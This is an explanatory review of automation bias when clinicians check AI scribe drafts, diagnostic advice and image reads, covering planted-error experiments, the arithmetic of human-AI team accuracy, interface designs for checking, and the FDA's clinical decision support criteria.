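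Other ratings of harm vary widely. O'Kane and colleagues report that 44% of sentences with invented content and 16.7% of omissions could cause major harm, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or management. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. In the scribe census, 476 of the 617 graded errors were critical, but the models had filtered out most minor errors before grading.

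At the Davis figure of 5.3%, 1,000 drafts would include 53 with a potentially serious error. If clinicians caught these as often as the senior radiologists caught seeded errors, about six would remain in the signed notes. If they did only as well as the weakest readers in the head CT study, about 36 would remain. We don't know whether clinicians who use AI scribes fall within this range.

An error that survives review may not hurt anyone. The false aspirin allergy would cause harm only if the patient later needed aspirin and a doctor withheld it because of the note. Someone might catch the error first if a nurse asked about allergies again or the patient mentioned taking aspirin last year. But colleagues may also copy the allergy into later notes, making it look better established each time. None of the studies described here followed patients to see what happened. To measure harm, researchers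 would have to find the errors in signed notes, trace which ones influenced later care, and compare those patients' outcomes with the outcomes of patients whose clinicians wrote their own notes.

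## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice on diagnosis and images?

Like an AI scribe's error, wrong diagnostic advice can go unnoticed, but it can also persuade a clinician who would have reached the right answer alone. Researchers can measure this effect by planting errors in the advice, and their results vary a lot. In one experiment, inexperienced readers got about 80% of cases wrong when the advice was wrong, while in another the most experienced readers showed no overall change.

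### The mammography experiment

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard breast-imaging score that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

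| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so lack of evidence does not explain these results. They also had a heatmap that they could turn off, as the illustrations in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still got more than half of these cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for more tests.

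The size of the drop is a poor estimate of what to expect in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Frequent errors tend to keep reviewers alert, which could make the drop smaller than in a clinic, but radiologists may read less carefully when no patient can be harmed, which could make it larger.

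The radiologists also read every mammogram with a suggestion on the screen, so the experiment has no unaided score for comparison. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, for example, right suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

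### Missed findings and false alarms

An AI can also mislead a radiologist by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study had few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike the mammography experiment, it measured how readers performed without AI. The readers had the same images both times, so they seem to have taken the lack of a prompt to mean there was no cancer.

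False alarms had a more uneven effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI markings and once without. Some markings wrongly pointed to harmless variations, such as an artery that splits and rejoins.

Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marking. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14 out of 30, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The very experienced readers' result is the clearest sign among these studies that some clinicians can resist wrong advice, at least when it points to a spot they can inspect. But 30 readings are too few to rule out a modest effect, and an unchanged total could hide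 some readings that got better and others that got worse.

The results can also depend on which decision the researchers measure. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists chose both a BI-RADS category and a management plan. When they saw wrong AI risk estimates, their choice of category got slightly worse, though not statistically significantly, while their choice of plan got significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category, they still changed the plan to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

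A study that recorded only the category would therefore have found little automation bias in these trainees. But the plan matters more to the patient, because it determines whether she has a biopsy, a repeat scan or nothing. The trainees may have been confident in their own reading of the image but less sure what to do about it, and so more willing to follow the AI's advice on the plan.

### Wrong advice from language models

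Language models give advice in sentences, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can resist such advice when it is wrong. According to Sánchez, all 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either unmodified advice from a language model or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six written cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model.

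Physicians who received the faulty advice reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified advice. The training therefore did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training helped. As in the mammography experiment, the advice was wrong far more often than a doctor would expect from a product on the market.

People seem to follow wrong advice from other people in much the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If so, a hospital can't solve the problem just by teaching staff to distrust AI.

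How hard the advice is to check may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to corroborate. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Sánchez offers the untested hypothesis that a radiologist can easily check a marked region by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would fit the aneurysm study's results. It fits the mammography experiment less well, since those radiologists could look at the image too, although a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image rather than a mark on one spot. Adding explanations does not reliably make checking easier, as Jabbour and colleagues found when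 clinicians followed biased predictions.

Most of these experiments give the doctor a complete written case, but in a real consultation the doctor is still collecting the evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and also reported a sign of over-reliance. A wrong suggestion at this stage could affect which questions the doctor asks, so the evidence needed to catch the error might never be collected. For example, if the AI suggests a muscle strain, a doctor who accepts it might not ask about recent travel, and so never learn of a long flight that would have pointed to a blood clot.

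### Can a human check make the results worse?

Clinicians can reject correct advice as well as accept wrong advice, so a checker who is less accurate than the system could make the final decisions worse. This is probably the most serious objection to mandatory review.

A study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026 shows why the objection matters. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask a patient and which tests to order, and updates its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases drawn from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians working alone scored 36% with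 textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The gap was smaller in another test on emergency cases, described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). An OpenAI model was right or close to right 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians.

Neither comparison measured what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. A simple formula shows what that would depend on:

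Team accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, u is the share of its right answers that the clinician overrides, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the clinician replaces with the right one. The first part of the formula counts the right answers that the clinician keeps, and the second part counts the wrong answers that the clinician corrects.

For MAI-DxO on the hard cases, a is 0.83. The values of u and c are assumptions. Suppose that clinicians wrongly override 10% of right answers and correct 36% of wrong ones, the same as their accuracy on the whole set:

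Team accuracy = 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.747 + 0.061 ≈ 0.81

The clinicians and the AI together do slightly worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the clinicians would correct about 61 wrong AI answers and change 83 right ones to wrong ones.

Review improves accuracy only if c/u is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is 83% accurate, clinicians have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one. If it is 95% accurate, they have to be 19 times as likely. The table keeps the same assumptions about clinicians and changes only the AI.

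| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after review (u = 10%, c = 36%) | Highest u at which review still helps (c = 36%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 24% |
| 83% | 81% | 7% |
| 95% | 87% | 2% |

The same reviewer who improves a mediocre tool can therefore make an excellent one worse.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The mammography experiment gives rough estimates of u and c in one setting. When the suggested category was right, radiologists chose a different one about 18% to 20% of the time, so u was higher than the 10% assumed here. They chose the right category in 20% to 46% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. If all these percentages come from the 40 test mammograms, on which the suggestions were right 70% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall and the very experienced ones about 71%. In that case, the inexperienced group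 would have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

For the harder diagnostic cases, c could be well below 36%. The cases the AI gets wrong may also be the hardest for doctors, and seeing a wrong diagnosis may sway a doctor towards it. But c could also be higher if the AI makes mistakes that a doctor would find obvious. Small changes can reverse the result. On the emergency cases, where a is 0.80, if c is 47% and u is still 10%, team accuracy is just over 81%, slightly better than the AI alone.

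Both shares depend partly on how readily the clinician overrides the AI. A clinician who corrects 36% of wrong answers and overrides 10% of right ones has a d-prime of about 0.92. With the same d-prime but more reluctance to override, the clinician might override only 2% of right answers and correct about 13% of wrong ones. On the hard cases, the team would then reach about 83.5%, slightly above the AI alone. This is a problem for a hospital that relies on review as a safeguard, because the more accurate team would leave about 87% of the AI's errors uncorrected. To catch more errors without overriding more right answers, clinicians would need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hospital might help them by showing better evidence on the screen, or by asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

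Clinicians' skills may also change as they use AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season between the two periods could explain some of the drop. If doctors do lose skill, c could fall over time while the AI's accuracy rises.

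There has been evidence for several years that clinicians don't get the full benefit of an accurate AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a randomised trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians and six written cases. Sánchez reports that physicians with access to the model had a median reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

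The physicians solved the cases themselves and could use the model as they liked, so the trial did not test mandatory review. The score also measured the quality of their reasoning, not just the final diagnosis. The researchers suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. Only dismissing a correct suggestion would count as a wrong override in the formula.

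Breast screening shows that people and AI can also work well together. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In the final analysis, both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and the rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no worse with AI-supported reading.

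MASAI is much stronger evidence about routine practice than a laboratory study with 27 readers. Even if some radiologists followed wrong prompts, AI-supported reading found more cancers overall than reading without AI. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' checks raised or lowered the AI's accuracy.

### Which errors does the check catch?

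Supporters of human review can reply that average accuracy treats all errors alike. In the example with 1,000 hard cases, clinicians corrected about 61 wrong AI answers and overrode 83 right ones. Suppose the wrong overrides mostly confused one mild viral illness with another, while the corrections included several missed strokes. Patients would be better off with review, even though accuracy fell. Review does more good than harm here if the average correction prevents more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average wrong override causes.

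The reply depends on clinicians catching the severe errors, which the accuracy scores don't measure. Clinicians could just as easily make the severe errors themselves. A doctor who has never seen a certain rare disease may overrule an AI that has identified it, and the low scores on the very hard cases suggest this could happen often. To find out, researchers would have to grade each correction and each wrong override by how much it would affect the patient.

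Clinicians are better placed to catch errors that come from local circumstances because, as Price points out, they usually know the patient and the setting. A family doctor may know, for example, that a patient never takes the tablets listed in the record. The simulated cases contain only the information their writers included, so they probably understate how often this knowledge matters.

Clinicians can't detect some other local errors because they see a tool's alerts one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of possible sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. An audit across many patients can find such a failure, but asking each doctor to check each alert more carefully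 probably won't.

It is also unclear how accurate MAI-DxO would be in a hospital. EconoTimes notes that the study compared it with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that the simulations did not measure patient outcomes.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study could show how often doctors and the AI disagree about real patients, and which is right when they do. It would not directly measure u or c, because the physicians will evaluate patients without seeing the AI's answer, and seeing it might change their judgment.

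## Which changes to the interface improve checking, and at what cost?

A clinician who sees the AI's answer straight away may never form their own to compare it with. Some design changes are meant to prevent this, and others highlight the parts of an output that most need checking. These changes can slow clinicians down, annoy them or lead them to reject good advice.

### Reading first

In a read-first workflow, the screen shows the patient's case but hides the AI's answer until the clinician has entered a judgement. The clinician then sees the AI's answer and decides whether to revise that judgement. This workflow may leave a record that the clinician formed an independent view, which could matter to a jury.

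In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after giving their own on up to six written cases. Graders who did not know the order scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 82% and 85% runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI's opinion first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

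The researchers measured accuracy and planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their result, which seems to count against reading first, can't show which order catches more errors. The AI scored 87% alone (the abstract gives 90%), so physicians could raise their scores just by agreeing with it. An order that encourages agreement will do well in such a test and badly when the AI is wrong.

Reading first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. Six physicians in that group did not follow the instructions, and without those six the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. For a doctor who used such a tool for ten patients a day, an extra 92 seconds each would add up to about 15 minutes.

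Clinicians who commit to an answer might also be reluctant to change it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. But physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did revise their answers after seeing the AI's opinion, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

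The order of work can influence the AI too. These physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Its instructions told it to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake gives false reassurance. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, reports that clinicians' input can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. A maker could avoid this influence by having the AI answer from the case alone and storing the answer until the clinician has committed to their own.

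### Prompts that ask for a judgement

Reading first is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think. Other forms make users wait for the advice, or require them to say why it might be wrong before they can accept it.

The best-known study of such prompts in AI tools, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), comes from outside medicine. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the prompts reduced over-reliance more than standard AI explanations did. But people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) argued for building similar prompts into clinical tools. For software that predicts a patient's one-year survival, they suggested a few brief questions or a checklist.

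Medicine used forcing strategies long before AI, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to avoid common reasoning errors diagnosed written cases more accurately, and another study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

Later tests with AI also had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about a patient's risk of violence. None of the three forcing prompts in the study reduced bias from AI recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and raises the problem of alert fatigue among physicians.

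A doctor can answer a prompt to justify accepting a draft without looking at the evidence. Someone who has to do this for 30 drafts a day will probably settle on a stock phrase by the end of the week. Makers may therefore do better to save these prompts for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as stopping a blood thinner.

### Highlighting doses, allergies and doubtful passages

A tool can highlight items by risk or by uncertainty. Highlighting by risk means always marking items such as allergies and doses, even if the software rates them as likely to be correct. Highlighting by uncertainty means marking items the software rates as possibly wrong, which helps only if it can detect its own mistakes.

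*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports trial evidence for a version of highlighting by uncertainty. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for each case. The software averaged ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

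This is one of the more encouraging results for a change to the screen, but physicians got both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The overall score also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so physicians might have rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both.

A reassuring signal may make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it, which could do harm when the answer is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model that cited sources. When a citation supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without it.

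The wording of AI advice also affects how people act on it. *Just Following AI Orders* describes an experiment in which clinicians and non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead of an instruction, their decisions stayed unbiased. For a drafted letter, this would favour "dose differs from the chart" over "change the dose to 5 mg". However, a flag that is easy to ignore may also help less when it is right.

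Highlighting by risk seems to have little trial evidence behind it. It could improve checking of the marked items but worsen it for everything else. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of important errors in a plain draft, while with highlighting they catch 85% of those in marked items and 40% of the rest. Overall detection then rises to 67% if 60% of the errors are in marked items, but falls to 58% if only 40% are. A maker therefore needs to know where its tool's errors occur before deciding what to mark. An allergy missing from the draft leaves no text to highlight, so the tool could always show an allergy field and mark it when it is empty.

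An interface change that works in a pilot may not work in a full trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six non-AI prompts in medical record software that improved adherence to a diabetes guideline by about 5 percentage points in two pilot clinics. The prompts showed no effect in the full randomised trial.

### Approving a document section by section

A tool can also require the clinician to approve each section of a document separately, so that nobody can sign the medicines list without at least scrolling to it. Different people could then approve the parts they know best, such as a pharmacist for the medicines and a nurse for the feeding plan.

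Approving each section separately would require more clicks. A doctor who writes 24 notes a day, with five sections in each, would have to give 120 approvals. At five seconds each, these would take ten of the 16 minutes a day that Rotenstein and colleagues found scribes saved. Doctors could also start clicking out of habit. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

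After testing a related design, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) proposed that physicians approve AI-drafted reports section by section, but they have not tested this. Their January study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, used AI to draft reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses were keeping to their treatment. Each section explained what had happened, why it mattered and what to do next, with the relevant charts beside the text. The physician could edit any sentence in place and then approve the whole report.

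Three physicians reviewed 24 cases, most of them urgent, and rated the drafts about as good as the reports they wrote by hand (an average of 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant equal quality). They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, raised one minor concern and found no safety-critical problems.

Yet the physicians did not report saving time. Their average score for time saved was 4.79, where 5 again meant no different from writing by hand, and one physician rated the drafts as significantly worse. The researchers attribute this to an "accountability paradox", in which physicians felt they had to check everything, however good the drafts were, because they remained responsible for the reports.

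The physicians' caution was reasonable because they could not know in advance that a draft was safe, and 24 cases without a serious problem are still compatible with a true rate of serious problems of about 12%. The study also had no group with less responsibility for the result, so it can't prove that accountability was the reason. The time finding comes from ratings, not from timing the work.

### Permission to check selectively

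Suppose a hospital's software highlights doses and allergies in discharge letters. A doctor checks those, skims the rest and signs. The skimmed part gives the wrong date for a follow-up scan, and the patient's cancer is diagnosed three months late. The doctor signed the whole letter, so they may be held responsible for the wrong date.

Shared CAIRE, a British project on AI decision support, found that the clinicians and patient actors in its study all agreed the clinician would be liable whatever happened. A cautious doctor will therefore read everything, and the highlighting will save no time. A busier doctor may skim and not tell anyone, so the hospital won't know which parts are going unread.

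To let clinicians check selectively, a hospital has to specify in writing which parts of which documents they may skip, and name who will sample those parts for errors and who is responsible for errors that get through. It should first have evidence that important errors in those parts are rare. For example, if an auditor checks 300 standard advice paragraphs and finds no important errors, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1%. Without a hospital policy, the doctor takes all the risk of using the tool as its designers intended, though a policy can't settle what a court or professional regulator would decide.

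### When checking becomes a burden

Checking everything also wears people out. In their study of kidney specialists and obstetricians, Zhu and colleagues warn that an AI that demands constant, laborious auditing risks becoming a burden instead of a support. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three junior ones. Seniors took longer per case with the tool than without it (an average of 132 seconds versus 114), while juniors took less time (75 versus 111).

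The extra checking may have helped. Among eight clinicians at one hospital, the five seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% with the tool, while the three juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. But both groups were small, and neither change was statistically significant.

To reduce the burden, Zhu and colleagues suggest showing the overall risk trend and its three main drivers first. The clinician would see the rest on request, or when the software detected something unusual. They also want designers to enforce some friction so that novices can't passively accept an answer. These aims conflict, since a screen that hides detail makes passive acceptance easier. Giving junior clinicians more prompts than senior ones might help, but this would need testing. The warning about burden is also a judgement based on interviews and sessions of about an hour, rather than on observations of clinicians' fatigue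 over months.

### What the screen can't fix

Some evidence on longer use comes from outside medicine. Faas and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition, felt cut off from students and colleagues, and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference.

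The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had some reason to, because the course team used it only once to update the assistant, and no change to the interface could have made up for that.

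The 2025 grading workshops by Faas and colleagues, also outside medicine, support the same conclusion. Participants preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses and borderline cases rather than check every answer. A better display could help them find such cases, but they also wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities, which an employer has to provide. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat time, resources and the division of responsibility as organisational matters, separate from the interface. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

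The table applies this division to a clinician who checks AI drafts.

| Problem | What the interface can do | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes too long | Put the evidence beside the statement | Leave time for checking in the schedule |
| The clinician fears blame for skipping anything | Record what the clinician checked | Say what clinicians may skip and who answers for it |
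| The clinician can't reject an output | Provide a way to edit or stop it | Give the clinician authority to use it |
| The same error keeps coming back | Make it easy to report | Make sure someone fixes the cause |
| The work is monotonous | Let reviewers sort and filter drafts | Limit the volume and vary the job |

These problems may become more common in hospitals. AHRQ describes clinicians' work as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs.

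### Planting errors in live work

Airports use software to keep baggage screeners alert during monotonous work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the software projects stored pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. Screeners see more targets than they otherwise would and learn whether they caught each one, and managers can measure their performance.

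In *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* (2018), Phelps, Callen and colleagues asked academic radiologists about doing something similar with fictional patients. Of the 153 respondents, 31% thought it was a good idea and 44% disagreed. Only 10% of those invited replied, so the figures may not represent the profession. The most common objection was time away from clinical work (89%), followed by confusion when a radiologist tried to report an urgent finding in a patient who did not exist (84%). Many also feared liability in court (72%).

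The software could put a wrong dose in one of every 50 AI drafts. After the doctor signs, it would restore the right dose and reveal the test. A doctor who signs 100 notes a week would meet about 90 planted errors in 45 weeks, enough to estimate that doctor's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. A department of 50 such doctors would meet about as many planted errors in a week.

Planting errors raises a stronger safety objection in medicine than at an airport, because the false dose is actually in the draft, while the fictional gun is only in the scanner image. The doctor might phone a pharmacist about the dose before signing, or a software fault might leave it in the record. A hospital could plant only harmless errors, but then it would measure attention to errors that matter little. Fictional patients would be safer and could work for scans or record summaries, but not for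 a scribe, because the doctor would know that the consultation never happened.

It is also unclear how much planting errors in live work would improve clinicians' attention. In the breast-screening study described earlier, test cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double reading. Phelps and colleagues note that rarity seems to affect radiologists' performance only when fewer than 1% of cases are positive, and important errors in AI drafts may be more common than that. Planting errors may therefore be more useful for measuring how many errors clinicians catch than for helping them catch more.

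### A test to run before buying

A hospital can avoid most of the danger of planting errors by doing it before it buys the tool, in copies of old records that nobody will act on. *SimClinician* (2025) argues that decision support should be judged by how clinicians accept, override or defer to it under the pressures of work. The hospital should therefore test two interfaces with its own staff, at their normal workload.

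Suppose a hospital wants to compare plain drafts of discharge letters with drafts that highlight doses, allergies and follow-up dates. Thirty doctors each review 100 letters, 50 in each interface, during ordinary shifts with the usual interruptions. One letter in ten contains a planted error. Every faulty letter appears in both interfaces, but no doctor sees the same letter twice. Half the doctors start with the plain version and half with the highlighted one.

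This gives 150 reviews of faulty letters in each interface. If the true detection rates were 60% and 75%, a test of this size would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, or somewhat less if doctors vary a lot. The results might look like this:

| | Plain draft | Highlighted draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 90 of 150 (60%) | 113 of 150 (75%) |
| Sound letters wrongly flagged or changed | 68 of 1,350 (5%) | 81 of 1,350 (6%) |
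| Average time per letter | 3.0 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

If 5% of real drafts contain an important error, highlighting would catch about one more such error for every 133 letters. At an extra half minute per letter, doctors would spend about 67 minutes for each additional error caught. That may well be worthwhile to stop a wrong dose of insulin, but the hospital has to schedule the extra time. Otherwise, doctors will have to check something else less carefully.

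The hospital should also count errors in highlighted text, errors in plain text and omissions separately. If doctors catch more wrong doses but fewer omitted diagnoses, the overall detection rate could rise while the letters become more dangerous.

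## How does the US Food and Drug Administration judge whether a clinician can review the basis of advice?

Under US law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of its advice for themselves. Applying this criterion is different from testing clinicians' review directly, which a hospital can do by planting errors in a tool's output and counting how many its clinicians catch. The FDA does not oversee software that meets all four criteria as a device, so patients depend more heavily on the clinician's own check.

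### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency explains how it reads the section in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. To qualify, a software function has to meet all four criteria:

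1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
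4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

Under the first criterion, software that flags a thyroid nodule on ultrasound or a bleed on a CT scan is a device, even if a clinician can easily check its output. The difference between medical information and a pattern can be small. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The third criterion rules out software that advises patients or caregivers, and only the fourth concerns whether a clinician can check the advice.

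### What the clinician should be able to see

The FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should list the information it needs and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. Each time it gives advice, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Makers can take another approach if it also lets clinicians independently review the basis of the advice.

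One of the agency's examples is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure by applying practice guidelines to a patient's record. The software meets the fourth criterion because it names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information is missing.

In another example, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written report and the patient's record. The decision isn't urgent, and the maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software is still a device, because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A maker therefore can't keep its software from counting as a device just by telling clinicians to use their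 own judgement.

Some of these disclosures help with verification more than others. If the kidney software shows that it relied on a creatinine result from last March, the doctor can look for a newer one. A description of the training data may help the doctor decide whether to trust the software for patients like this one, but it can't show that a particular recommendation is wrong. Fok and Weld drew this distinction between explanations that let a person verify an answer and those that don't.

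Disclosure can also give clinicians more to read than they have time for. The FDA advises makers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. In one example, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies and gives the clinician a brief summary of each study's strength and a reference to the full report. If a ranking used six studies and each report took 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take two hours. Most clinicians would probably read only the summaries, so the quality of their check would depend largely on how well the maker had written them.

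### Why urgent advice does not qualify

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, however much the maker discloses, because the FDA considers the clinician unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. Such software is still allowed, but its maker has to meet the rules for medical devices.

The agency links this to automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. It considers the bias stronger in urgent situations because users can't adequately weigh other information, and cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decisions. It also takes into account how automated the software is, but doesn't set out levels of automation in the guidance.

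The guidance pairs similar tools that the FDA treats differently. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for the tools on the left. Those on the right fail the fourth criterion, according to the slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

| Outside the FDA's enforcement | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
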